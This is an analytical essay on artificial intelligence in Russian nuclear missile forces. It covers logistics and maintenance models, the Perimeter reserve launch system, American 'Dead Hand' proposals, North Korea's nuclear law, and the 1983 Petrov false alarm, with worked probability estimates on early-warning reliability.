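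Matvienko and Uvarov propose "non-linear adaptive extrapolating filters" for weapon reliability. Such a filter estimates the next value in a series of noisy readings, then corrects itself when the real value arrives. If the pressure in a tank reads 100, 98 and 96 units on successive days, a simple filter predicts 94. If the next reading is 90, the filter adjusts its settings to reduce the four-unit error, and a technician may want to look for a leak. A non-linear filter can do more than add up past readings in fixed proportions, which helps when a part deteriorates slowly for years and then quickly. But a filter that adapts too readily can adjust to a slow leak and fail to reveal it.

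Decision support is the most sensitive class, and Matvienko and Uvarov include both everyday and combat management in it. An error in a plan for scattering launchers before an attack may be harder to correct than one in a holiday roster. The European Leadership Network quotes military authors who want better and faster decisions from existing automated systems but complain that the data are voluminous, varied and contradictory. The data might include one report that a launcher is at its field position and another that the only bridge on the way there is down. A program that drops either report without telling the commander hides the most important fact, that the reports conflict.

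Stefanovich expects machine learning to help move forces out of the way of an attack and to improve plans for retaliation. He worries more about automation bias than about machines fully replacing officers. An opponent who tampered with the incoming data could corrupt the program's output and so mislead an officer who trusts it.

### The 2015 supply model

The crew of a mobile launcher on patrol needs fuel, food and spare parts, and must receive them without revealing the launcher's location. In 2015 A. V. Isayev and three co-authors published a model of an automated system for managing these supplies in peace and war. Stefanovich reports that they estimated the system would improve control, make communications more stable under electronic attack and greatly reduce how much information units transmit.

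According to the Knowt summary, which attributes the proposal to the Peter the Great Military Academy, the management cycle (presumably the time from a report of a need to an order that meets it) would shrink by a factor of 1.9. Information processing would be 2.8 times faster on average, and decision-making 1.3 times faster.

These three figures are compatible if processing took about three-fifths of the old cycle. For example, if a 100-minute cycle had 59 minutes of processing and 41 of deciding, making processing 2.8 times faster and deciding 1.3 times faster would cut them to 21 and 32 minutes. The total of 53 minutes would make the whole cycle 1.9 times faster. On these assumptions, the commander's own work is shortened by less than ten minutes, and about four-fifths of the saving comes from handling reports faster, which is plausible for an office that previously copied figures by hand.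 These speedups give little indication of whether the system makes good decisions.

According to the summary, the system also doubles the likelihood that an order gets through under nuclear or electronic attack. That is possible only if the likelihood under the old system was 50 per cent or less. The claim could describe a rise from 45 to 90 per cent, but also one from 5 to 10 per cent, which would leave most orders undelivered.

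Sending less information could account for much of the improvement. If a message has fourteen parts and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of arriving, the whole message arrives intact only 23 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for a message of seven parts. This benefit comes from shorter messages, so a well-designed paper form might achieve some of it. The orders in a supply model are presumably for delivering goods, so the result cannot be applied to launch orders, which are sent under different rules.

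Isayev and his co-authors could calculate only what follows from their assumptions about units, roads and radio links. In a war, a depot may have burned down, or the last stock report may be six hours old because the clerk has been killed. If a report is false, processing it faster sends trucks to the wrong place sooner. A better test would be an exercise with real units in which the organisers cut some of them off without warning and compared the new system with the old one. Neither Stefanovich nor the summary mentions such an exercise.

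It is also unclear how much AI the system would contain, because fixed automation can count stocks and calculate deliveries. Stefanovich discusses the model as AI in logistics, which fits the encyclopaedia's broad definition of AI.

### Forecasting the failure of a part

The second study got as far as a physical test. O. V. Gaivoronsky, D. N. Kartunin and I. A. Voytsekhovsky presented it at a Russian astronautics conference in 2018, and it appeared in the collection of abstracts. They used a neural network to forecast how much longer a missile system's components would work. Their title refers to systems whose parts wear out unevenly. The age of such a system is a poor guide to how long its parts will last, because a launcher may have a nearly worn-out pump on a chassis with years of life left.

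The main step is to decide which measurements matter. Technicians record signs of wear, such as vibration, temperature or electric current, and the model weights each by how much it helps the forecast. If vibration had a weight of 0.6 and temperature 0.1, with both measured on the same scale, a rise in vibration would shorten the predicted life six times as much as an equal rise in temperature. The real weights depend on the equipment. Gaivoronsky and his colleagues emphasised this weighting because they wanted to apply it later to different kinds of missile-force equipment.

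Stefanovich notes that the Strategic Missile Forces keep a great deal of old equipment and have repeatedly extended the service life of their missiles. He therefore thinks forecasting software should be very effective at keeping this equipment ready and controlling costs.

Stefanovich reports that a full-scale experiment on air-conditioning equipment confirmed the model's viability. The supply model has less evidence to support it. However, air conditioners are unusually convenient to test. They run for thousands of hours, their wear is easy to measure, and researchers can let one run until it breaks to check how accurate the forecast was.

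A missile stands almost idle for years and then has to work once, for minutes. Its seals and propellant age chemically, often in ways that installed sensors would not detect. No one can fire enough missiles to learn the failure rate precisely. Even twenty successful launches in a row would not rule out a failure rate of nearly 14 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The experiment therefore supports only the general method of ranking measurements. The weights learned from an air conditioner would be useless for a rocket motor, and the branch would have to collect new data for each type of part.

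War would change the data again, because crews would drive launchers harder and over worse roads, and nearby explosions would cause kinds of damage that the maintenance records do not contain. An overly optimistic forecast would also do more harm than an overly pessimistic one, since it would keep a missile that cannot fly on alert, with commanders counting on it, rather than lead technicians to replace a good part early. The ministry might still prefer the optimistic forecast because it gives a reason to postpone buying replacements, so a physical inspection should still precede any extension of service life.

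Even a model that only worked for air conditioning might be worth having, since electronics at a launch site need cooling too.

### Plans and purchases

Neither study is evidence that the missile forces bought anything. Anna Nadibaidze, who researches military AI at the University of Southern Denmark, explains in Meduza's *Forget 'The Terminator'* (2026) why people should read Russian military journals with caution. Official policy would be a better guide, but the defence ministry did not publish the concept for AI-enabled weapons that Sergei Shoigu, then defence minister, approved in 2022.

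The state armaments programme for 2027–2036, which the Kremlin finalised in December 2025, is a stronger sign of official intent. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*, the programme envisages broad integration of AI into strategic nuclear forces, air defence, communications, command systems and other areas. This supports what CNAS (2024), an American research organisation, expected, which was that Russia would probably apply AI to the command and management of its nuclear forces. But strategic nuclear forces include submarines and bombers as well as land-based missiles, and the integration could involve anything from managing spare parts to planning retaliation.

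Working systems are easier to find elsewhere in the armed forces. In *ИИ уже стал фактором военного превосходства*, Сотак (2026) interviewed Shcherbinin about Svod, a set of linked digital services that show soldiers the situation in the air, on the ground and across the radio spectrum. By September 2026, all six Russian groupings of forces were using it to some extent. Shcherbinin insists that Svod provides situational awareness and is not an automated system for commanding troops. The Defence Ministry has also installed a reference and recommendation system based on a large language model in a confidential part of its network, according to Kommersant's *В Минобороны рассказали о режиме военно-технических экспериментов* (2026).

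The missile forces could borrow some of this technology, but they would find it hard to improve it the way the ministry does. When a soldier reports that a function of Svod has failed, the developers fix it and send the new version to every user. Crews in a missile command post would use some functions for real only in a nuclear war, so a flaw could go unreported for years.

### Who completes the order

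Senior missile officers set one limit on AI, which is that people must remain involved in controlling nuclear missiles. Karakaev, the commander of the Strategic Missile Forces, describes the system that delivers combat orders as automated rather than automatic, so a person has to complete its work. He also says that progress in AI will not allow the branch to give up its human duty shifts. Fazletdinov holds that no level of AI should exclude people from the control of nuclear missile systems. The Knowt summary reports a strong consensus among Russian military scholars on this point.

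Karakaev and Fazletdinov made these statements before Shakirov's report appeared in November 2023. In a December 2025 interview with the army newspaper Krasnaya Zvezda, reported by TASS (2025), Karakaev said that the branch's drone fleet had more than doubled in a year and would later include reconnaissance and strike aircraft. He was still in command the following October, when he led an exercise in which crews of Yars mobile missiles practised marches and changes of position, according to Kommersant's *Минобороны проверяет Владимирское ракетное объединение РВСН* (2026). His earlier distinction remains the clearest public account of how the branch intends to deliver orders.

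Karakaev's rule still allows software to choose the communication link, check that a message is complete and confirm that a launcher received it. Five of Matvienko and Uvarov's eight classes, including network routing and pattern recognition, could also affect which reports the officer sees beforehand.

Karakaev has promised to keep the duty shifts, but their members may still lack an independent source of information or the time to use it. The promise also depends on the command posts, and the people in them, surviving long enough to send the order.

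## Perimeter and the case for automatic retaliation

Soviet planners in the 1970s feared that a "decapitation" strike could prevent retaliation by killing the country's leaders before they could order it. In response, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a reserve system for sending the launch order when the people who normally give it are dead or out of contact. Perimeter, which Western writers call Dead Hand, is the closest thing to automatic retaliation on the public record. The evidence does not support those writers' frequent description of it as a machine that could fight a nuclear war by itself.

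### Waiting for the explosions

Perimeter makes sense only in light of the Soviet decision to absorb an attack before retaliating. Pavel Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, traces this decision to a dispute in the late 1960s, when rival missile designers argued for different strategies. A government commission recommended retaliating with whatever survived. Soviet planners considered launch on warning but rejected it, partly because the Soviet Union had no radars far forward of its own territory and would have detected incoming missiles too late to give its leaders time to decide. American missiles of the 1970s were also too inaccurate to destroy most Soviet silos.

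In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. If the warning system reported an attack, the political and military leaders would confer by telephone and could issue a "preliminary command". This opened the channels that carry launch orders but did not launch any missiles. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Even then the leaders could decline to respond, for example if a single explosion looked like an accident. From the early 1980s the forces also prepared to fire during an attack, but only after the first explosions.

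Because those explosions might be in Moscow, the preliminary command also authorised at least one reserve command post to order a launch itself. The post's crew first had to confirm nuclear explosions and establish that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone.

*Strategic Command and Control*, by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), instead describes launch on warning as the basis of the Soviet system and, later, the Russian one. Podvig's account is more convincing because it explains why planners chose to wait and draws on an interview with a Soviet weapons official and a book by Valery Yarynich, a former command officer. Podvig accepts that the procedures technically allowed launch on warning. Russia's current doctrine mentions that option, though he thinks this may be meant to keep an attacker uncertain. Because the geography has not changed,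 he infers that the basic procedure has not changed either.

### Rockets that carry an order

A reserve post needs a way to reach the missiles after an attack has cut cables and destroyed radio stations. Perimeter uses a command rocket, which carries a radio transmitter instead of a warhead. The rocket broadcasts the launch order as it flies across the country, and surviving missiles in silos receive the order and fire without any action by their crews. *Is the Dead Hand back?* (Podvig, 2026) says that later versions can also reach mobile launchers, submarines and bombers, and stresses that Perimeter is only one of many channels for the order.

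American intelligence tracked a test of Perimeter on 13 November 1984 but did not at first notice anything unusual. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, reconstructed the test from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system. The General Staff sent part of the unlock codes to a radio station near Moscow, which could then act without further instructions. The station passed a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket took off and relayed the order to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which launched forty minutes after the rocket and flew to a test range in Kamchatka.

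Blair wrote that the people at the radio station had only "certain mechanical procedures" to perform and that the rest of the apparatus was totally automated. His source, Yarynich, later clarified that people in a protected command post would make the final decision, according to *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (Khodorkovsky, 2026), by the exiled Russian businessman who founded the Dossier Center, an investigative group. Accounts differ on how many people would decide. Khodorkovsky writes of officers, whereas the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising a magazine article, says one man would have the authority. In both accounts, the automatic part begins after a human has made the decision.

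### The automatic version

Soviet officials considered removing that human at the design stage. In one version, the command rockets, once activated, would launch unless an order to stop arrived within a set time. Planners dropped this version because they might have been unable to stop the process, as The Insider explains in *Times report says Russia reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system* (2026).

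The idea came up again in 1985, when Oleg Belyakov, head of the Communist Party's defence industry department, complained in a memorandum that a proposal for fully automatic retaliation was receiving too little attention. Under the proposal, the leaders would switch the system to automatic when war seemed imminent and tell the adversary they had done so. Podvig concludes from the Soviet documents that the leadership did not give the idea enough support and that the system never operated this way.

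There is much less evidence for the claim that Perimeter runs on AI. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, repeats a report that AI software is the central component, but labels it unconfirmed. The reported activation conditions don't require AI, since a simple circuit could check for explosions and a dead telephone line.

Perimeter's existence is better established. Karakaev, the missile forces' commander, confirmed in a 2011 newspaper interview that the system was on combat duty. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system*, published in September 2026 as part of a joint investigation with The Sunday Times and the Dossier Center, described a large expansion of Object 1335, a command bunker inside Mount Kosvinsky Kamen in the Urals. Procurement records from 2018 to 2024 list more than 600 kilometres of electric cable.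 A Russian colonel wrote in 2025 that the facility had gone on combat duty in 2023.

Podvig rejects the word "reactivated" because he believes the bunker was never shut down. A poster on the history of its military unit that the Dossier Center found dates the start of construction to 1982. The records show what builders took into the mountain but reveal little about how the equipment works. According to BFM.ru's *The Times* (2026), a Russian news report on the investigation, the British newspaper acknowledged that it could not confirm the exact purpose of individual parts.

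Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who helped develop Perimeter and later led work on a new control component, wrote in a veterans' newspaper that the upgraded system can retaliate in either "automated" or "automatic" mode. In automatic mode, once the leaders had activated the system, no officer in the bunker would have to make a final decision. Khalin should know what the equipment can do, though he has an interest in praising his own work. Podvig thinks this ability already existed in the 1980s. Neither man reports that Russia has ever used the automatic mode.

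### Why a reserve system might prevent a war

The best argument for Perimeter is that it lets its owners wait before retaliating. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, a post quoting Wired magazine, gives the view of Yarynich and another Russian source, Zheleznyakov, that the system was meant to stop Soviet leaders from launching too early. Without a reserve system, a leader who hears that missiles are coming must either fire on an unconfirmed report or risk dying with the arsenal unused. With Perimeter, the leader can issue the preliminary command and wait. If the alarm is false, there are no explosions and no launch. If it is true, others can retaliate after the leader's death.

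Automatic retaliation also reduces the reward for killing leaders. An attacker who expects the launch order to go out anyway gains little by destroying the government, and loses the people who could agree to stop the war.

This second effect depends on the opponent knowing about the system, and the Soviet government did not explain its launch procedures to the United States. Blair's article appeared almost nine years after the 1984 test. Perimeter can therefore have done little to deter the United States in the 1980s, but it could still have calmed Soviet leaders, since only they needed to know about it for that.

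Both benefits come mostly from having a reserve system at all. According to an estimate in one Soviet document, about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, and these could destroy 80 targets in the United States. Suppose that, without a reserve system, the launch order had a 10 per cent chance of getting out after a decapitation strike. The attacker would then lose 8 targets on average. A crewed reserve post that succeeded 90 per cent of the time would raise this to 72, and a machine that succeeded 99 per cent of the time would raise it to 79. The difference between 72 and 79 is very unlikely to change a government's decision to attack.

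A supporter of full automation could answer that the crew might refuse to retaliate, since by then it would save almost nobody. If the attacker saw a 50 percent chance of refusal, the expected loss with a crew would fall to 40 targets. That is a weakness, but 40 nuclear explosions should still deter almost anyone. The United States also relied on people to ensure retaliation. According to Blair, from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s it gave some commanders authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and there were signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

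### The American proposal

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, argued that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI, because shorter warning of an attack could leave a president too little time to choose a response and send the order. They quoted an engineer who thinks a hypersonic cruise missile might give only six minutes' warning, compared with thirty for an ICBM.

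In "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'" (2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin considered making American missiles mobile so that more would survive, attacking first when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to strike, and placing American missiles close to rivals to push them into arms control. They saw serious drawbacks in all three options and proposed an AI system. The president would choose responses in advance, and software would detect an attack, select the appropriate response and direct the forces. They acknowledged that AI often fails and that a program cannot learn nuclear war by playing it repeatedly, as it can the board game Go.

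*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) restated the proposal in more detail. A newly elected president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would analyse the warning data and remind the president of the chosen response that fitted best. In automatic mode, it would authorise that response itself. The president could switch to automatic mode in a crisis and notify the adversary, almost exactly as Belyakov wanted in 1985.

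Lowther and McGiffin say their system would serve a similar purpose to Perimeter. But Perimeter's reserve post waits for nuclear explosions, while their automatic mode responds to weapons still in flight. It would be launch on warning without a leader's decision, so the best argument for Perimeter, that it lets a government wait, counts against their proposal. Mobile missiles, which they passed over, are closer to the Soviet solution.

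Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, summarised the idea as giving AI control over the launch button. Lowther and McGiffin reply that the president would make all the decisions beforehand and the software would only match an attack to one of them. But the software would still have to determine whether an attack was happening, and the president's careful choice of responses would not protect against an error there.

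O'Brien (2019) gave the main reply in *Whither Skynet?*, disputing that leaders have so much less time. The Avangard glider is slower than an ordinary ICBM over a long distance, so it gives more warning. Cruise missiles fired at Washington from submarines are a real danger, but they have been for decades. O'Brien is probably too confident about the Avangard, because a glider flies lower than a ballistic warhead, so ground radars would confirm it later. Still, American missile submarines at sea would survive any of these weapons, and an attacker who killed the president would have to expect them to retaliate.

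O'Brien supports using AI to sort intelligence. In 1962 the CIA had photographs of a Soviet ship loading at a port near a nuclear warhead store and unloading in Cuba, but analysts did not connect them until January 1963. Software might have connected them in time. Launch decisions are different because an enemy would feed false data to the sensors before a war and destroy many of them once it began. O'Brien would rather spend money on mobile command posts, spare communications, or aerial refuelling for the president's aircraft. Submarines could also carry a "letter of last resort", written instructions for use if the government has been destroyed. These measures address the loss of leaders without relying on a computer to recognise a nuclear attack. American policy has since moved in the direction O'Brien favours, with officials promising human control.

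### North Korea's law

In September 2022 North Korea's parliament adopted a law that gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the country's nuclear forces. If an attack endangers the command system, the law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", according to a plan decided in advance.

The text mentions no computer or sensor, and officers with sealed orders could comply with it without a machine. "Automatically" may mean only that they would not wait for a new order from Kim.

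The condition for firing is more troubling than the method. Perimeter's crew must confirm nuclear explosions and the loss of the leadership, whereas the North Korean law requires only that an attack, nuclear or not, endanger the command system. South Korea openly plans to strike the North's leaders with conventional missiles in a war. A few such missiles, or a false report of them, might meet the condition. The law also does not specify who would judge the danger if Kim could not be reached. This vagueness may help deter an attack on Kim, but it would make the law a poor specification for a computer program.

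### Two kinds of failure

A reserve post can fail to retaliate only after an attack has happened. Retaliation could not undo that attack, though it might destroy weapons the attacker was holding for another strike. The main harm would come earlier, if an opponent expected the post to fail and attacked for that reason. Retaliation by mistake would start a nuclear war, killing millions of people and bringing a real nuclear attack on the country that owned the machine.

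A machine is therefore worth having only if it prevents more wars than it starts. Suppose a crewed reserve system leaves a one in 10,000 chance each year of a decapitation strike, and replacing the crew with a machine would reduce this by a tenth. The machine would prevent one war every 100,000 years on average, so it would have to launch by mistake less often than that. Soviet designers similarly wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. But nobody can measure a rate that low. Forty-one years without a mistaken launch would rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about 7 per cent a year.

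Belyakov's procedure would also lengthen the period of danger. Leaders normally issue the preliminary command after a warning of attack, so the reserve post might hold its authority for half an hour before the attack arrived or the warning proved false. If the system were left on automatic through a two-week crisis, the post would hold that authority more than 600 times as long. In that time, a single accidental nuclear explosion in Moscow could satisfy both remaining conditions, because it would be a detonation on Russian soil and would also cut contact with the leadership. RAND lists Dead Hand falsely indicating an attack as one of three routes to an unintended nuclear war.

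Podvig thinks critics put too much weight on whether the last step is automated. If an officer turns a key whenever a red light comes on, replacing the officer with a machine changes little. Podvig worries more about automation in assessing early warning and, in Russia, in issuing the preliminary command.

He is right that an obedient officer adds little safety, but officers have not always obeyed. The missile forces' command centre once sent out a preliminary command by mistake, and only one missile division raised its readiness. The others recognised the error. It was peacetime, and they had good reason to doubt the message. A crew that had detected explosions and heard nothing from Moscow would have much less reason to doubt, though it could still try other radio channels and wait. Machines usually replace people because they are faster, but a crew whose bunker can withstand a direct nuclear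 hit has little need for speed.

### Would machine learning do better?

Machine learning might improve one part of such a system, the sensors' ability to distinguish a nuclear explosion from an earthquake or a conventional blast. Governments have recordings of many examples of each, including about 2,000 nuclear tests. A program trained on these recordings might do better than a fixed threshold, and engineers could test it on recordings left out of its training.

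But a program could learn only from simulations how to judge whether silence from the capital means the leaders are dead. Fixed conditions are crude, but officers can understand them and engineers can test them one by one. They are also hard to fake, since an enemy would have to set off a nuclear explosion to satisfy one of them. A program that judged attacks from warning data alone would be open to the deception O'Brien describes.

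As a safeguard, Lowther and McGiffin propose using several algorithms of different designs, which must all agree before an assessment goes forward. If three algorithms each raised a false alarm once in 1,000 cases and their errors were independent, all three would be wrong together once in a billion cases. But if a tenth of each algorithm's errors came from a flaw in the simulations used to train all three, they would be wrong together about once in 10,000 cases. Lowther and McGiffin want a human to step in when the algorithms disagree, but in the situation that is supposed to justify the automatic mode, that human may be dead or have only a few minutes to act.

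A better use of machine learning would be to let a program delay a launch but never cause one. For example, it might delay a launch if the reported explosions did not match the seismic records. This would make a failure to retaliate slightly more likely and a mistaken launch less likely, which is a good trade because a mistaken launch is much worse.

Stefanovich considers a fully automatic retaliatory strike technically feasible. He describes autonomous launch through Perimeter as a theoretical possibility and says that a human always remains in the chain. However, he expects that giving launch authority to machines "may well return to the agenda" if strategic stability deteriorates quickly. In such a crisis, exercises, cyberattacks and broken communications would also make false signs of an attack more common. If Khalin is right about the upgraded equipment, Russia's leaders could order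 the system into automatic mode without years of engineering.

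## Early warning and the false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded at Serpukhov-15, a Soviet command centre south of Moscow, and a screen showed that a missile had been launched from the United States. Over the next few minutes, it showed four more launches. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly told his superiors that the alarm was false. The incident suggests that a warning is worth little without an independent way to check it. Writers on AI and nuclear weapons often cite it to argue that a machine in Petrov's place would have started a war, but it is weaker evidence for that claim.

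### Sunlight on clouds

The satellites that raised the alarm belonged to a Soviet system called Oko, Russian for "eye". Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, describes their elongated orbits, which kept them high above the northern hemisphere for hours at a time. They viewed the American missile fields at a slant, so that the hot exhaust of a rising missile would stand out against black space.

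This angle should also have kept reflected sunlight out of the satellite's images. According to the usual explanation, the sun, the satellite and a layer of high cloud lined up that night in a way the designers had not planned for, and the software classified the glare as rocket exhaust. The software assigned the report a high reliability rating.

The journalist David Hoffman, who interviewed Petrov for his book *The Dead Hand* (2009), explains why Petrov doubted the alarm. Petrov expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles, since five would leave the Soviet Union able to destroy the United States in reply. He knew that Oko had entered service only the year before and still had faults. Specialists who watched the satellite's pictures directly could see no exhaust plume. Petrov judged the alarm false before American missiles would have risen above the horizon of the ground radars,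 which later detected nothing. He afterwards called his decision a fifty-fifty guess.

### What Petrov could decide

Petrov had no power to launch anything. His job was to judge whether the warning was valid and report to the command of the warning forces, which kept the General Staff informed. The General Staff could then bring in the political leaders.

Bailey's *Stanislav Petrov* repeats the popular claim that Petrov "prevented the end of human civilization". Some historians dispute this because much still had to happen between his report and a launch. His superiors could have questioned the report, and within minutes the radars would have shown no incoming missiles. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that nobody could have decided to use nuclear weapons on the basis of one source of information. The mission had an obvious interest in making Soviet procedures look safe,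 but Podvig's later research on Soviet command supports its claim. Since the procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions before launching, a false alarm that commanders believed would probably have led to a preliminary command and a frightening half hour, but no launch.

The case for Petrov's importance rests on the state of the Soviet leadership. Three and a half weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and the ailing general secretary, Yuri Andropov, feared an American surprise attack. Leaders in that mood might have abandoned their own procedure. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, called the episode the closest the world had come to an accidental nuclear war.

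Petrov very likely prevented a dangerous alert, but only possibly a war. Nobody can know what another officer would have done that night, but he thought the result depended on who was on shift. He had trained as an engineer, and said that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders. Any of them would have satisfied a rule that an officer must check each warning just as well as he did.

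### Putin's example

Vladimir Putin cited the story on 1 October 2026 at the Valdai Discussion Club, an annual meeting of Russian officials and foreign-policy specialists. He said AI could already make decisions on its own in civilian and military work, and that people would give it more and more responsibility. He conceded that nobody can match a machine's speed. Life.ru quotes him as saying that people have other qualities, including intuition and the ability to make non-obvious decisions that turn out to be the only right ones.

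Putin then described the five reported missiles. In remarks carried by Zvezda, he said that "any algorithm would have classified this as an unambiguous reason" for launch on warning, but that an experienced officer suspected a fault. According to Vesti, he called the limits on AI in security a question of humanity's survival. He said the same day that it was essential that weapons of mass destruction never be used, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Says World Is Living Through Dangerous Moment and Warns of Risk* (2026).

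In Zvezda's summary of his account, he imagines that Petrov might have believed the system and ordered Soviet missiles to launch, but Petrov could not have ordered a launch. The account is also wrong that any algorithm would have called for a strike. A programmer could have written Petrov's first reason as a rule that would have given the right answer instantly: if the satellites report fewer than ten missiles and the radars have not confirmed them, report a probable false alarm.

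It would also have had a serious weakness, because an opponent who learned of the rule could open with nine missiles aimed at the leadership. Petrov's reasoning had the same weakness, but the opponent could not know that he would be on duty or how he would reason. Putin's general point still holds in the sense that people are useful in a warning centre partly because they can notice when a situation is not the one the designers had in mind.

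As policy the speech was vague. Putin did not specify which decisions software must never make.

### How often an alarm is real

Petrov's distrust of a system that rated itself highly reliable was reasonable because nuclear attacks are so rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a real attack occurs on one day in 100,000, or about once in 274 years. Suppose also that a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of days without one.

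That sounds like an excellent sensor. But over 100 million periods there would be 1,000 attacks, of which it would report 990, and 99,999,000 periods without an attack, in which it would raise 99,999 false alarms. Only 990 of its 100,989 alarms would be real, or about 1 per cent. The general formula, known as Bayes' rule, is

share of alarms that are real = (*p* × *d*) ÷ (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*),

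where *p* is the chance of an attack in a given period, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. Because *p* is tiny, *f* dominates the result. Raising the detection rate from 99 to 100 per cent would change almost nothing.

The table compares this sensor with three possible changes to the system. In the last two rows, the system raises an alarm only if both sensors report an attack.

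| Arrangement | Real attacks reported | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 990 | 99,999 | About 1% |
| One sensor with a tenth of the false alarms | 990 | About 10,000 | About 9% |
| Two independent sensors | 980 | 100 | About 91% |
| Two sensors that make the same errors | 990 | 99,999 | About 1% |

A second sensor of the original quality helps far more than a tenfold improvement in the first, provided their errors are independent. However, the pair misses 20 attacks in 1,000 instead of 10. If the errors are identical, the second sensor adds nothing. If even a tenth of each sensor's false alarms come from a cause that affects both, the share of alarms that are real falls from 91 per cent to about 9.

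The estimate also depends on what people believed before the alarm. In a severe crisis, a planner might put the chance of an attack at one in 1,000 per day. An alarm from the single sensor would then have a 50 per cent chance of being real. Taking the political situation into account is good reasoning, but it also makes a false alarm more convincing to leaders who already expect an attack, which was the danger in Moscow in 1983.

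### Jobs for AI in a warning centre

AI could reduce false alarms by classifying signals better. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that would compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. A rocket's exhaust brightens, moves and stops in a characteristic way over a few minutes, whereas sunlit cloud does not. A program that had learned this difference might have rejected the 1983 signal before the siren sounded. In 2024 the American company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to reduce false missile tracks for the US Space Force. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile.

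Agahi also suggests using AI to monitor the sensors. If one satellite's readings drift in a way the others' do not, the program can alert operators that the equipment may be at fault. This seems easier than recognising an attack, since sensors produce normal readings all day and engineers can study the ones that break.

Sensor fusion combines reports from several instruments into one estimate. A fusion program first decides whether a flash seen by a satellite and a track from a radar belong to the same object. It then weights each report according to the instrument's known errors. Saltini and colleagues expect the American warning system to use AI for sensor fusion, to reduce false positives and confirm threats sooner. They think AI could also help separate real warheads from decoys.

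Fusion done badly destroys the advantage in the third row of the table. Suppose a program learns from past data that satellite reports are usually right, and therefore accepts a fainter radar echo as a match whenever the satellites have reported a launch. A false satellite report then makes a false radar confirmation more likely. The operator still sees two sources on the screen, but their errors are no longer independent.

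Stefanovich sees a more ambitious role for AI in Russian warning. He thinks it could assess the threat and predict the damage, helping officers understand an attack's scale, source and possible intentions and prepare a response. Judging the scale mostly means counting, and once a radar has measured a missile's path, standard physics gives the area where its warheads may land. The source is easy to identify if a missile comes from a known silo, but much harder if it rises from the open ocean, where several countries' submarines may be on patrol.

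Sensors do not record an opponent's intentions. A program might detect that every predicted impact point is a missile silo and infer a counterforce attack, but it cannot determine from the sensor data whether the opponent will stop there. Agahi similarly argues that even a correctly detected launch may be misunderstood without its political and military context. A wrong estimate of intentions would also be harder to catch than a wrong missile count, because radar may not be able to disprove it.

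### Learning from attacks that never happened

A program can learn from real data what a single launch looks like, because rockets carry satellites into orbit every week and armed forces regularly test missiles. It would have only simulations of a large attack, so it would learn the engineers' assumptions about how the opponent would attack.

False alarms are rare too. The sensor in the example would raise about eleven in thirty years, perhaps each with a different cause, so training on ten of them might not help a system recognize the eleventh. Before September 1983, the designers of Oko had no recording of the glare that caused its false alarm. If they had thought to simulate the glare, they could simply have corrected the software.

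The usual score for a program, the share of its answers that are correct, is also misleading here. A program that always reported "no attack" would be right in 99,999 periods out of 100,000 but useless. Testers would have to measure missed attacks and false alarms separately. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a program detects at least 99 per cent of attacks, they would need to test it on about 300 real attacks without a miss. They can run thousands of simulated attacks instead, but these include only attacks that somebody has imagined.

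### What Russian warning officials say

According to the Knowt summary of Shakirov's report, a Soviet research institute opened in 1962 in Zelenograd, near Moscow, under the physicist Vitaly Stafeyev to study the use of neural networks in missile defence. That summary is also the source for the views of three Russian specialists, so the same caution applies here as before.

Andrey Zhuravlev, a lieutenant colonel, argues that people can no longer process the volume of imagery from modern radars and wants neural networks to do it. Yury Anoshko, head of a company that works on warning systems, would let AI handle the mathematics and diagnose faults in radar stations. He insists that people must make any decision based on warning data, because a software error could have "irreversible consequences", and cites the film *Terminator* as a warning. The two positions are compatible, but an officer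 who needs a neural network to read radar imagery cannot easily check the network by reading the imagery himself.

The third, Sergey Suchkov, who headed Russia's main missile-warning centre, described a North Korean missile launch that the system detected automatically in March 2022. According to an extract from the European Leadership Network report, staff made "the final decision on the validity of the launch" after analysing the missile's parameters.

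Suchkov was probably referring to the test of 24 March. According to Open Nuclear Network's *24 March 2022 DPRK ICBM Test*, the missile climbed to more than 6,200 kilometres and landed in the sea west of Japan, only 1,080 kilometres from its launch site. It was North Korea's first apparent full-range ICBM test since 2017. The missile was a real target on an unusual path, and Russian officers classified it correctly.

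The 2022 case is limited evidence of human judgment. The missile was real, so the staff accepted the system's warning. They were also assessing a single launch by a country that was not at war with Russia, on a steep path that kept the missile in flight for more than an hour, whereas Petrov had to reject the system's warning within minutes. The case shows that Russia's procedure includes a human check, but a useful test of that check would require a convincing false alarm.

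Missile defence follows a similar rule. The Don-2N radar near Moscow can automatically track more than 100 complex ballistic targets, but an operator must press a button to launch the interceptors. How well this step guards against a mistaken launch depends on what the operator knows at the time.

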